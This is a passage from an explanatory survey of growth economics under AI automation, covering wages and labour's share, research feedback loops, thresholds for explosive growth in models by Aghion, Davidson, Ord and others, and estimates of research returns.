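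An elasticity of one across tasks can also be enough for growth to continue forever if firms have a machine for nearly every task. In *Machines as Engines of Growth* (Zeira 2006), some tasks, such as a chief executive's, need extremely expensive machines. Firms first automate the tasks with the cheapest machines. This makes the remaining workers more productive and raises their wages, and the higher wages make the next machine worth buying. If the average logarithm of machine costs across all tasks is finite, the return on capital never falls below the return in a fully automated economy. Growth continues forever if that return is high enough for people to keep saving, and otherwise it eventually stops.

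### Labour's share and the wage

Labour's share of income falls towards zero in most of these models, but the wage need not fall with it, because the wage is labour's share multiplied by output per worker. In Zeira's 2006 model, the share falls towards zero while wages rise without limit, because output grows faster than the share shrinks. The table's row for an elasticity of two shows the same pattern. Trammell and Korinek find that wages rise rapidly if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, since an enormous stock of capital still makes labour somewhat more productive. They credit the point to the economist William Nordhaus.

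Perfect substitution removes that gain. No employer pays a worker more than it costs to use a robot that does the same job, so the wage equals the robot's yearly cost, and more robots do not raise it. Cheaper robots can lower it, because investors put more of their capital into robots and less into the equipment that makes each worker productive. In Trammell and Korinek's robot model, with α = 0.4, halving the cost of a robot cuts the wage by 24%. Wages still rise if general technology improves fast enough to offset this. If the number of robots that a dollar buys grows by 10% a year, general technology has to improve by more than 4% a year for wages to rise.

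Wages in Hanson's model follow a similar course. They rise with output per person while computers do few jobs, then fall as fast as computer prices, which halve every two years in his example. Wages could fall below what a person needs to live on. Human income could still rise quickly, but only for people who own capital.

Wages can fall even if machines can't do everything. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. For example, suppose there are 20 workers and 80 machines, a machine does one worker's work on any automated task, every task matters equally, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. With no automation, the wage is 1. When machines can do half the tasks, it rises to 2.6, because the workers concentrate on the other half, where labor is scarce. At 70% automation the wage falls to 2.0,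 and at 80% it returns to 1. Workers are then no scarcer on their tasks than machines are on theirs, so the two are interchangeable. With 980 machines, the wage at 80% automation would be 14, and it would return to 1 only when machines could do 98% of the tasks.

Korinek and Suh find that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough for capital to keep up, but that they collapse if machines eventually do every task. When they fitted a version of the model to economic data, wages rose and then fell to a low level. Trammell and Korinek think the initial rise is robust, but they are less confident in the size of the later fall, because the same data are compatible with quite different wages after full automation.

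Two further complications make the wage hard to predict. Standard models imply that more capital raises wages, but Acemoglu (2024) argues in *Capital and Wages* that this depends on capital accumulation not changing which technologies firms develop and use. Customers may also keep buying some services only from people. Zeira extends his 2006 model to include a service that machines cannot help produce, and labour's share then settles at a positive level. It is 60% if people devote two thirds of their consumption spending to such services and discount the future by about 5% a year. Labour's share in a rich automated economy could therefore depend heavily on tastes.

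For the next few years, the supply of capital may matter more than these long-run results. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues model the United States until 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output is 32% higher than without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Workers as a group would then earn about as much as without AI (1.32 × 45/60 = 0.99), and the whole gain would go to the owners of capital. Wages would be 11.5% lower than without AI in cognitive jobs and 34% higher in other jobs. They attach no probability to this scenario. They add that in the long run the economy can build more machines, so the return on capital goes back to normal and the gains pass to wages. This holds only while some work still needs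 people.

### What the machines have to be able to do

The Y = BK economy requires machines that do physical as well as mental work. If AI were confined to computers, people would still have to do the building, repairing and caring. Raising f from 0.4 to 0.7 with such a system would double growth in the simple version of Zeira's model without causing an explosion. The effect would be smaller if physical and mental tasks substituted poorly for each other. The extreme scenario to 2030 leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why its model stops there.

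Machines also have to be able to make machines. If the factories that build robots still needed people in fixed proportion, the stock of robots could grow no faster than the workforce in those factories. Automating only the production of capital goods can be enough for fast growth. In another model that Trammell and Korinek discuss, machines reproduce without labour, while machines and people together make consumer goods under a Cobb-Douglas production function. If capital grows by 15% a year and has an exponent of 0.4, consumption grows by 6% a year and workers keep 60% of the income from making consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek call this an edge case, because it requires an elasticity of substitution between machines and people of exactly one.

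Finally, sustained growth requires that no scarce input be fixed in quantity. If land, energy or minerals earn even 5% of income and technology stands still, growth in the Y = BK economy eventually stops. With that 5% share, B initially at 0.4, 20% saving and 5% depreciation, capital would grow about 12,000-fold before it stopped growing, although its growth rate would have halved after a 64-fold increase. Fixed inputs also worsen the outlook for wages, because people and machines compete for the same limited resources.

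## Machines that do research and improve themselves

In the Y = BK economy, growth accelerates only if better technology arrives from outside the model. Machines that did research would produce that technology themselves. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outperforms the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

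### From better machines to an explosion

Good's definition describes a machine that beats people at every part of research, which is a strong assumption. Such a machine is a better designer than the people who built it, so it can presumably improve on their design, unless that design was already the best possible. But the argument does not show how large each improvement will be. Suppose a machine with an ability of 1 designs one with an ability of 1.5, which designs one with 1.75, and each further improvement is half the size of the last. Every machine in the series designs a better one, but ability never passes 2.

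From one generation to the next, the designer gets better, which speeds up the work. The remaining improvements may also get harder to find, which slows it down. A single equation can represent the balance:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

S is the machine's ability, measured in units chosen so that the equation needs no other constant. Dividing the rate of change of S by S gives its growth rate, S^(−β), so each doubling of ability takes 2^β times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

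| β | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take | Eventual course |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 16 days | 3.3 years | infinite ability after 3.4 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 10 years | exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 23 years | 75 years | growth rate falls towards zero |

Good's conclusion requires β to be below zero, but his premises do not rule out a positive β. If β is positive, ability still rises without limit, and in the last row it rises a thousandfold in 75 years.

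The β in this equation is a net figure. In Jones's equation for research, β measures how much harder progress gets for researchers whose ability stays the same. Here the researchers are machines, and their ability rises with S. If a machine that is twice as able does twice as much research, the net figure is Jones's β minus one. If Jones's β is 3, the net figure is 2 and progress fades, but if Jones's β is 0.5, the net figure is −0.5 and ability explodes.

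Aghion and colleagues doubt that earlier discoveries speed up later ones on average, because of evidence that innovation is getting harder. They consider two reasons why it is getting harder. Human researchers have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier of their field, and a machine that can absorb much more of what is already known might escape this burden. Researchers may also find the best ideas first, as anglers might catch the easiest fish in a pond. AI would not remove this second difficulty, because being better at finding ideas does not increase the number there are to find.

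Infinite intelligence would not necessarily mean infinite output either. Aghion and colleagues divide work into cognitive and physical tasks and think it uncontroversial that production needs both. If superintelligence transformed only the cognitive tasks, its direct effect on output might be modest. The effect could be larger if more able machines did research that improved physical work at an ever faster rate. Productivity in physical tasks would then explode too, unless natural laws limited it.

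### Research that output pays for

The single equation also leaves out the cost of research. Machine researchers need hardware, and a richer economy can buy more of it. Better machines could therefore speed up research directly, by being better researchers, and indirectly, by raising the output that pays for more machines. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) call these loops technological and economic feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, and analyse them for several technologies where advances in one aid the others.

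With one technology for the whole economy, the model of Aghion and colleagues needs only two equations. Output still follows the Cobb-Douglas function, and research now uses capital as well as people:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

dA/dt = K^γ R^(1−γ) A^(1−β)

R is the number of human researchers. The exponent γ, between 0 and 1, is capital's share in research, meaning how much of the work laboratories, instruments and computers do. If the numbers of workers and researchers stay constant, growth cannot come from adding people. Three steps then give the condition for an explosion.

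Dividing the research equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, g, which is proportional to K^γ / A^β. More capital raises g, while a higher level of technology lowers it because new ideas become harder to find.

Better technology eventually brings more capital. If people save a constant share of output, capital stays roughly in proportion to output, so K is proportional to A K^α. Solving for K shows that it is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).

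Finally, put this into the growth rate, which becomes proportional to

A^(γ/(1−α) − β)

If the exponent is positive, better technology makes technology grow faster, as in the blow-up equation, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. The condition for this is

γ > β(1−α)

If technology doubles and α = 0.4, capital and output eventually rise 2^(1/0.6) = 3.2-fold. They would rise more if labour's exponent, 1−α, were smaller. If γ = 0.1, 3.2 times as much capital raises research effort by only 12%, because people still do most of the research. Meanwhile, ideas have become harder to find. For the United States economy as a whole, estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply a β of about 3.1, so research effort would have to rise 2^3.1 = 8.6-fold to keep technology growing at the same rate. Since it rises by only 12%, growth slows.

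Keeping capital in proportion to output is a simplification, because capital lags behind when growth accelerates. Aghion and colleagues' original published proof did not rely on this simplification, but it contained a mistake. Philip Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof, so the condition still holds.

### How much automation the feedback needs

Automation changes the exponents. If machines take over a share f_A of the research tasks that people do today, capital's exponent in research rises from γ to γ + f_A(1−γ). If machines take over a share f_Y of the work that people do in making goods and services, labour's exponent there falls from 1−α to (1−α)(1−f_Y). The condition becomes

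γ + f_A(1−γ) > β(1−α)(1−f_Y)

If β = 3.1, 1−α = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, then without automation the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 3.1 × 0.6 = 1.86.

Automating research alone cannot satisfy the condition, because the left side is only 1 even if machines do all the research. A doubling of technology would then raise research effort 3.2-fold, short of the 8.6-fold increase required.

Automating goods production alone can do this, but only when automation is nearly complete. The left side stays at 0.1, so the right side must fall below 0.1. This requires 1−f_Y to be below 0.1/1.86 = 5.4%, which means machines would have to do about 95% of the work in goods production.

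If the same share f of tasks is automated in both sectors, the condition is 0.1 + 0.9f > 1.86(1−f), so f must exceed 1.76/2.76, or about 64%. Automation in each sector makes automation in the other more effective. With research fully automated, machines would need to do only 46% of the work in making goods.

The thresholds depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find:

| β | Research alone | Goods alone | Both equally |
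|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 83% | 33% |
| 2 | impossible | 92% | 52% |
| 3.1 | impossible | 95% | 64% |
| 6 | impossible | 97% | 78% |

Automating research alone can suffice only if β is below 1/(1−α), which is about 1.7 here. Whether automating goods production alone suffices depends much less on β, because labour's exponent and the right side of the condition both approach zero as f_Y approaches one, whatever β is.

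The 64% threshold is a share of the tasks that people do today, weighted by their importance in production, not a share of jobs. Growth would not jump when the economy crossed it. If the workforce grows by 1% a year, the same equations give long-run growth in output per person of 0.6% a year without further automation, 2.6% when machines have taken over half the human tasks in both sectors, and 9.6% when they have taken over 60%. Growth would therefore already be several times today's rate before the threshold. Just past it, the explosion could be very slow. Starting from 1% annual growth in technology, with capital in proportion to output, technology would take about 600 years to become infinite at 65% automation, about 100 years at 70% and about 27 years at 80%.

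Automating research alone still raises growth for a while, possibly by a lot. Trammell and Korinek estimate that with software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling every ten months. At that pace, research effort could rise a hundredfold in five and a half years. With β = 3.1, a hundredfold rise eventually makes technology 4.4 times better and output per person about 12 times higher than they would otherwise have been. This is a level effect, but it is large enough to produce years of very fast growth.

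Such growth in chips could not continue forever if people still had to build them, but Trammell and Korinek note that spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of American output, so it could grow a lot before this limit mattered. They find that automating research alone raises the long-run growth rate of technology only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. They add that the surge might become permanent in practice, because faster research would also shorten the time until machines could do the rest of the work.

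### Increasing returns

If machines do everything, the condition becomes much easier to meet. Erdil and Besiroglu base their main argument for explosive growth on this case. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when the stock of all machines and equipment, AI workers included, rises by 1% while technology stays the same. If building a second copy of the whole economy would double output, d is one. Let r = λ/β be the returns to research, the percentage by which a lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually raises technology. Growth is explosive if

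r + d > 1

When all the machines and equipment double, output rises 2^d-fold directly, because there is twice as much of everything that produces it. Research effort also doubles, which eventually raises technology 2^r-fold. With d = 1 and r = 0.32, the same estimate as β = 3.1, the two effects together raise output 2.5-fold. The economy's next doubling can then come sooner than the last.

If d = 1, any positive r is enough, however quickly ideas get harder to find. With r = 0.32, d can be as low as 0.68. The usual reason to put d below one is that land and minerals are in fixed supply, but they earn less than 5% of income. With d = 0.95, the condition would fail only if β were above 20. The condition holds even with the cautious numbers in Hanson's model, where doubling all inputs raises output by 71%, so d is 0.77 and d + r is 1.09. If his machines also did research, growth in his model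 would accelerate instead of holding steady at 45%.

The acceleration can still be gradual. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, when d = 1 and r = 0.32, the growth rate eventually rises by a factor of about 1.7 for each tenfold rise in output. With Hanson's d of 0.77, the factor is only 1.2.

This argument assumes that technology multiplies the output of everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a more general case, in which technology might be useful only in fixed proportion to machines and equipment. In that case, their proof guarantees an explosion only if r is above one half, so 0.32 is not enough. They prefer the multiplying version because Bloom and colleagues assume it when they estimate r.

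Erdil and Besiroglu consider the argument strong but not conclusive. The evidence for choosing between theories of growth is poor, and some economists think that institutions matter more than the number of people who have ideas. If they are right, adding AI workers might raise growth less than the model implies. After weighing this and other objections, Erdil and Besiroglu judge that if AI can do nearly all work, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which on their scale means a probability between 33% and 66%.

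### Ideas as combinations of older ideas

All these equations summarise the difficulty of research in one number, β, without explaining it. *Recombinant growth* (Weitzman, 1998) tries to derive that difficulty from how people produce ideas. In the model, researchers create new ideas by combining old ones, as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. If breeders cross varieties in pairs, 100 varieties allow 4,950 crosses and 200 allow 19,900.

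Potential ideas therefore never run out, and growth is limited by the capacity to process them into usable ones. For example, a breeding station with 19,900 possible crosses and enough fields to test 50 a year is limited by its field space.

An endless supply of combinations does not make progress easy, however. Building on Weitzman's work, Jones treats each combination as a recipe whose productivity is a random draw. If researchers have tried a million recipes, the next one has only about a one in a million chance of beating the best so far. For researchers to keep finding better recipes at a constant rate, the number they try has to grow exponentially. People cannot keep this up without population growth, but machines could if the economy used its output to build ever more of them.

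How much AI would help therefore depends on what processing an idea involves. If it is mostly reading, calculating and judging, machines could do it. Trammell and Korinek also discuss the possibility that ideas get harder to find partly because a human brain cannot consider large combinations at once. If so, larger AI systems might face a lower β than people do. But if processing an idea mostly means growing a crop for a season or following patients for years, additional machine researchers would soon have to wait for results.

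### What the thresholds assume

The 64% threshold depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which the Cobb-Douglas function sets at exactly one, in production and in research. With this value, the 36% of tasks that people keep never cap output, even when machines do a million times more of everything else. If the elasticity in research is below one, people become the weak link. Aghion and colleagues show that a one-off increase in automation then only has a level effect, and an explosion requires machines to do every research task. (This is for a β above zero.)

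If the elasticity in research is above one, human researchers are not essential, and ordinary investment in research equipment leads to explosive growth under fairly general conditions, even without further automation. Economies have invested in laboratories for more than a century without explosive growth, so Aghion and colleagues regard an elasticity below one as the natural case. On this view, the 64% is best read as a borderline result between two very different economies.

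The exponents also have to stay constant while technology improves enormously. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β comes from decades in which research effort grew by a few percent a year, and nobody has observed β in an economy with a hundred times as much research. The exponent could fall as machines find new fields to explore. Trammell and Korinek point out that if the number of possible technologies is finite, β must eventually rise without bound and progress must stop.

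The result also requires machine research to contribute as human research does. Trammell and Korinek give reasons why it might contribute more. Human research can expand only by adding people, who communicate slowly, while AI research can also expand by building larger systems whose parts work closely together. AI companies can also copy their best system, whereas adding human researchers means hiring less able ones. The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that average ability has declined as research has drawn in a larger share of the population. Without that decline, they estimate, λ/β would be about three fifths instead of one third. If β is 5/3, 1−α is 0.6 and λ is 1, the right side of the condition equals one before any automation of goods, so automating all research would be on the borderline of sufficient on its own.

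Machine research might also add less to growth. Some growth theorists explain steady growth differently, using models in which ideas do not get harder to find but extra researchers add very little because experiments have to follow one another. Automating research would then raise the growth rate to a maximum sooner, and growth would not explode. This account is hard to tell apart from Jones's because Bloom and colleagues estimate only the ratio of λ to β, which could be the same whether both are large or both are close to zero. Trammell and Korinek suggest that machines might lose less than people do by working in parallel, in which case the maximum might rise as technology improves. They say we can only speculate today about whether it would rise fast enough for an explosion.

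Research may also need information that only economic activity can provide. Trammell and Korinek describe this as learning by doing, and they suggest that even a large number of Einstein-level AI researchers would eventually have to wait for the economy to generate new data. They see AI's recent progress as an example, since it drew on the huge amount of text and images on the internet. If useful information grows in proportion to output, research would speed up only as fast as the economy grows.

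Finally, someone must be willing to pay for the research. An inventor profits from a new product only until a better one replaces it. Aghion and colleagues build a model in which each innovation takes two steps, one that machines can do and one that needs human researchers. As machines speed up their step, new products replace old ones sooner, so the human step earns less and people invest less in it, which can slow growth. Trammell and Korinek note that many models of this kind already treat capital as the only input to research and still do not predict explosive growth. In these models, inventions must arrive slowly enough for each one to repay its cost, and adding machine researchers does not change this.

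## Feedback between software, chips, general research and output

The models so far represent all technology with a single number, but AI workers depend on some kinds of research far more than on others. Better software lets the same computer do more work, better chips provide more computing for each dollar, and research in other fields mainly raises the output that pays for more chips. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek give each kind of research its own equation and work out when the feedback among them is strong enough for an explosion.

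### Two technologies that help each other

The simplest case has two technologies, say software (S) and chips (H), with a constant number of human researchers working on each:

dS/dt = H^a · S^(1−β_S)

dH/dt = S^b · H^(1−β_H)

The two βs again measure how quickly progress gets harder. The exponent a measures how strongly better chips speed up software research, and b measures how strongly better software speeds up chip research. If both βs are positive, neither technology would accelerate without help from the other.

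Suppose chips become 1% better and stay that way. Software research speeds up by a percent, and software keeps gaining on its old path until the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed. At that point software is a/β_S percent better than it would have been. By the same reasoning, software that is 1% better eventually makes chips b/β_H percent better. The original 1% improvement in chips therefore leads to a further improvement of (a/β_S) × (b/β_H) percent. Growth accelerates if this is more than 1%, so the condition is

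a·b > β_S·β_H

For an explosion, the product of the spillovers has to exceed the product of the diminishing returns. With β_S = 1 and β_H = 0.2, spillovers of a = 0.4 and b = 0.6 are enough, because 0.24 is more than 0.2. Each 1% improvement in chips leads to 0.4% better software, which leads to 1.2% better chips. If b were 0.4, chips would gain only 0.8%, and the gains would shrink with each round. A technology with steep diminishing returns can therefore contribute to an explosion if the other technology has mild ones.

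With more than two technologies, an improvement can feed back to where it started by many routes. A grid with a row and a column for each technology can capture them all. Each cell shows the percentage by which a lasting 1% improvement in the column's technology eventually raises the row's technology. If any improvement is run through the grid repeatedly, it ends up growing or shrinking by the same average factor each round, whatever the starting point. Growth is explosive when this factor, the grid's largest eigenvalue, is above one. A technology that benefits from others but doesn't improve any technology has no effect on the factor, although an explosion elsewhere would speed up its progress.

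### AI labour as hardware times software

To apply this rule to AI, Davidson and colleagues define effective AI labour as hardware multiplied by software. If the world's chips can run 5 million AI workers, a program that needs half as much computing per worker lets the same chips run 10 million. The stock of hardware also grows as a richer economy buys more chips and as better chips provide more computing per dollar.

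AI labour and people work together in four sectors: goods production, software research, chip research and general research, which covers everything else. Machines do a share of the work in each sector, written f_Y, f_S, f_H and f_A respectively. Each kind of research has its own returns to research, r.

Suppose AI labour rises by 1% while the number of people stays the same. In software research, effort rises by f_S percent, so software eventually improves by f_S·r_S percent. In chip research, computing per dollar eventually improves by f_H·r_H percent. Both improvements raise AI labour directly.

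The other two sectors raise AI labour by raising output. If the economy spends a constant share of output on chips, the stock of chips rises by the same percentage as output. Better general technology eventually raises output by f_A·r_A/(1−α) percent. As in Solow's model, dividing by labour's share, 1−α, accounts for the additional ordinary capital that accumulates as output rises. AI labour in goods production raises output by f_Y percent once capital has adjusted.

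The original 1% therefore leads to a further rise equal to the sum of these four effects, and growth is explosive if the sum is above one:

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

If the sum is 0.5, the 1% leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If the sum is above one, each round is larger than the last. The sum is also the largest eigenvalue of the grid, because all the feedback passes through AI labour. In money terms, a sum above one means that each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

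Without the software and chip terms, the condition is the same as in the model of Aghion and colleagues, with research that uses no capital at first. Meeting it would require automating about 65% of both goods production and general research. Adding software and chip research lowers this figure a great deal.

### The thresholds

Davidson and colleagues use an r of about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research, all taken from past records of research effort and progress. They use a labour share of 0.6. The table shows how much automation in each sector adds to the sum.

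| Sector | Weight on its automation | Added to the sum if machines do 10% of the work | Automation that would be enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods production | 1 | 0.10 | about 100% |
| Software research | 1 | 0.10 | about 100% |
| Chip research | 5 | 0.50 | 20% |
| General research | 0.53 | 0.05 | impossible |
| All four equally | 7.53 | 0.75 | 13% |

If machines do the same share of work in all four sectors, the threshold is 1/7.53, or 13%. If they work only in software and chip research, it is 1/6, or 17%. If they work only in software research, that research must be completely automated, and at r_S = 1 this only brings the sum to exactly one, where growth is exponential.

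Chip research has the largest effect because progress in chips has slowed so little as chips improved. A lasting doubling of research effort eventually makes chips 2^5 = 32 times better, software twice as good and general technology only 25% better. Davidson and colleagues write in their column that automating a task in chip research matters about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods. The formula gives a factor of five, and ten is close to the ratio between chip research and general research.

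The low thresholds depend heavily on r_H being 5. Lowering r_H to 2.5 would raise the threshold for equal automation from 13% to 20%, and lowering it to 1 would raise the threshold to 28%. Halving the returns to software research instead would raise the threshold only from 13% to 14%. If chip research gave no returns, machines would have to do 39% of the work in each of the other sectors.

Most of the feedback at the 13% automation threshold comes from the assumption that modest increases in chip research will keep bringing enormous improvements in chips. At that threshold, a million-fold rise in AI labour multiplies chip research effort by only six, because people still do 87% of the work. With r_H at 5, that sixfold increase eventually makes chips about 8,000 times better. The same rise in AI labour directly multiplies the output of goods by only about three.

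Long-run growth also rises steeply before the threshold. If the human workforce grows by 1% a year, the model's output grows in the long run by 1.5% a year without automation, 3.6% when machines do 8% of the work in every sector, 5.6% at 10% and 14% at 12%. Davidson and colleagues say that 8% automation doubles the growth rate, but with the rounded values above, doubling takes about 7%.

Companies have published figures that resemble f_S but measure something different. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the AI governance institute GovAI, cites an Anthropic report that AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal R&D in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If f_S were 0.26 and machines did no goods production or general research, an explosion would require them to do 15% of chip research. But f_S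 weights each task by its importance for software progress across the whole field, while the 26% is one company's count of supervised work.

Forethought's earlier essay *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* makes rough, qualitative judgements about the same loops, based on mathematical work that Halperin and Houlden had not yet published. It gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, the chip technology loop about 65%, and the chip production loop about 80%. The 50% for software is consistent with an r_S of about 1, the borderline value. The network model is much more favourable to chip research than the essay is, since fully automating chip research brings the sum to 5. It is less favourable to chip production, because automating goods production alone can bring the sum to at most 1.

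### When the explosion would come

The condition determines whether growth accelerates but gives no date. For dates, Davidson and colleagues simulate the model, starting from recent trends in AI.

| Automation in the simulation | Sum in the condition | Time until output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| All of software research, 5% of the other three sectors | 1.33 | about 6 years |
| 15% of every sector | 1.13 | about 16 years |
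| 20% of every sector | 1.51 | about 9 years |

(The paper's running text swaps the last two dates.)

Although its sum is not the highest, the scenario with full software automation gets there first, partly because software responds faster than chips. The equations behind Jones's adjustment times imply that when a technology's long-run growth rate changes, actual growth closes half the gap in roughly 0.69/(β·g) years, where g is the growth rate and λ = 1. The computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. Software improving at that pace, with β = 1, would close half the gap in about eight months. Chips whose computing per dollar doubled every two years, with β = 0.2, would take ten years. The low β slows the response of chip research, though it is also why chip research has such a large effect in the long run.

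Full automation also changes the software equation itself. With r_S = 1 and λ = 1, it becomes

dS/dt = S × C

where C is the stock of computing, so software's growth rate is proportional to the amount of computing. If the stock stays constant, software grows exponentially. If the stock grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of software rises at that rate too, which is a Type I explosion. Automating 5% of the other sectors lets better software increase the stock of computing in turn, and the explosion becomes Type II.

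The six-year estimate assumes more than the 13% threshold does. In the simulation, machines take over all of software research and 5% of other work at once, and those shares then stay fixed. The six years therefore count from a future date, and software research would presumably have sped up a good deal before then. The fixed shares also leave out any further automation that the explosion itself would bring.

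The date also depends on the current speed of AI progress. The world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Software improvements also cut the computing needed for the same result to a third each year. Together, these would raise effective AI labour nearly tenfold a year, if the computing needed to run AI workers has fallen as fast as the computing needed to train them. Halving every growth rate in the simulation, including the rate at which equipment wears out, would make every date twice as far away, so the six years would become twelve.

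The calibration is weaker on investment. It implies investment rates of 41% and 25% of output, which Davidson and colleagues call unrealistic, while earlier examples used a saving rate of 20%. The explosion condition does not include the investment rate, so lower investment would delay an explosion but not prevent it. How much this matters depends on the scenario. At 15% automation everywhere, software and chip research contribute only 0.9 to the sum, so there is no explosion unless higher output buys more AI labour. At 20%, they contribute 1.2 and could sustain the acceleration without feedback from output. An appendix gives a slower variant of the simulation.

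Davidson and colleagues also write that output might take many decades to become infinite when the sum is only a little above one. They call the six-year scenario an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration.

The baseline model also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so no task is essential. Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important to the economics of AI, but find that an explosion remains possible if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

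### How long one round of the loop takes

In the model, better software speeds up research at once. In practice, someone has to train a new AI system or build a chip factory first. The philosopher Toby Ord examines this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI systems that improve their successors. He defines the *generation time* as the time an improvement takes to go once around the feedback loop.

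If ability, S, follows dS/dt = S² from a starting value of 1, it becomes infinite after one year. If each improvement instead takes a year and adds S² to ability, ability is 2 after one year, 6 after two years, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. Ability then grows much faster than exponentially, but it is finite at every date because only a finite number of finite improvements can happen before then.

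Ord proves that a singularity in such a model requires infinitely many generation times to add up to a finite total while the improvements add up to an unlimited total. The size of each improvement matters little. If the nth round takes 1/n years, there is no singularity even if each round multiplies ability by an enormous factor, because the total time is infinite. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, a singularity occurs even if that round adds only 1/n to ability.

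In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both requirements. Machines design faster computers, and each doubling of speed halves the time the next one takes. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time each real generation takes could approach zero. Designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on chips, could take decades, and improving the initial training of a model takes months. Rewriting the software around a finished model may take seconds, but Ord expects the gains from such changes to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

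This matters most for the chip term, which has the largest weight and some of the longest rounds. In the six-year scenario, chip research supplies 0.25 of the 0.33 by which the sum exceeds one. If a generation of chips took two years, only three generations would fit in six years. The software loop is faster, but with r_S at 1 it is only borderline on its own.

Growth can still accelerate when generation times are long. Ord expects it to keep speeding up while AI shortens generations from human to machine speed. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth might continue exponentially at that much higher rate, then level off as improvements run out. On this view, a sum above one still means that growth is speeding up, but the simulation's dates are at best a guide to when the acceleration would be steepest.

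Ord adds that even smooth equations can accelerate without a singularity. If each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they benefit a little from each other's work, ability follows dS/dt = S·log S. Its growth rate then rises exponentially, which is a Type I explosion. Davidson and colleagues' equations cannot produce this from feedback alone, because they describe every effect with a constant exponent. Ord considers this zone between exponential growth and a singularity narrow when improvements are continuous, but the default when each round of improvement takes time.

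### More workers or better workers

Models that multiply hardware by software calculate a quantity of labour. More efficient software runs more AI workers on the same chips but does not make each worker more able. Ord therefore says these models describe a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards them as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also do research that makes them more intelligent, and a company would presumably pursue both efficiency and intelligence.

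The model could also be too optimistic because it assumes that more researchers can make up for less able ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible. It separates efficiency, the research that AI produces per unit of computing on tasks it can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. Gains in efficiency act like growth in the number of automated researchers. Gains in capability raise the share of tasks that machines can do, which Davidson and colleagues hold fixed in the simulation.

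Ord raises a related doubt about efficiency. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. On other tasks, performance might level off even with unlimited computing. If choosing research questions is one of these tasks, f_S could stay below one however efficient software became. Without full automation of software research, the six-year scenario would unfold much more slowly.

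Nobody has yet tested the combined condition directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists among its open problems estimating when acceleration sustains itself if higher output also feeds back into research, extending its model to treat software, hardware and data as separate sectors, and measuring the returns to research while an economy is off its balanced growth path. Davidson and colleagues use long-run estimates of these returns, but research effort and computing in AI are now growing far faster than any economy could sustain.

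## Estimates of how strong the feedback is

Most estimates of the returns to research, r, come from dividing one growth rate by another. On a balanced growth path, where technology and research effort both grow at constant rates, technology in Jones's equation grows λ/β times as fast as effort, so

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

where g_A is the growth rate of technology and g_R the growth rate of research effort. If effort in a field grows by 6% a year and its technology by 3%, r is 0.5, and a lasting doubling of effort eventually makes the technology 1.4 times better.

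The formula is exact only on a balanced growth path. Suppose a team of constant size makes a program 20% faster one year and 15% faster the next. Growth in effort is zero, so the formula gives infinite returns, even though the work is clearly getting harder. The ratio overstates r if progress slowed during the period and understates it if progress sped up.

### The whole economy and computer chips

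The estimate of β = 3.1 for the United States comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and two co-authors. They measured technology by TFP. To get a rough number of researchers, they divided investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Using the same data, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho calculate in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that research effort grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014 and TFP by 1.41%. Dividing TFP growth by research effort growth gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a slightly different method and got 0.32, which implies β = 3.1 if λ is 1.

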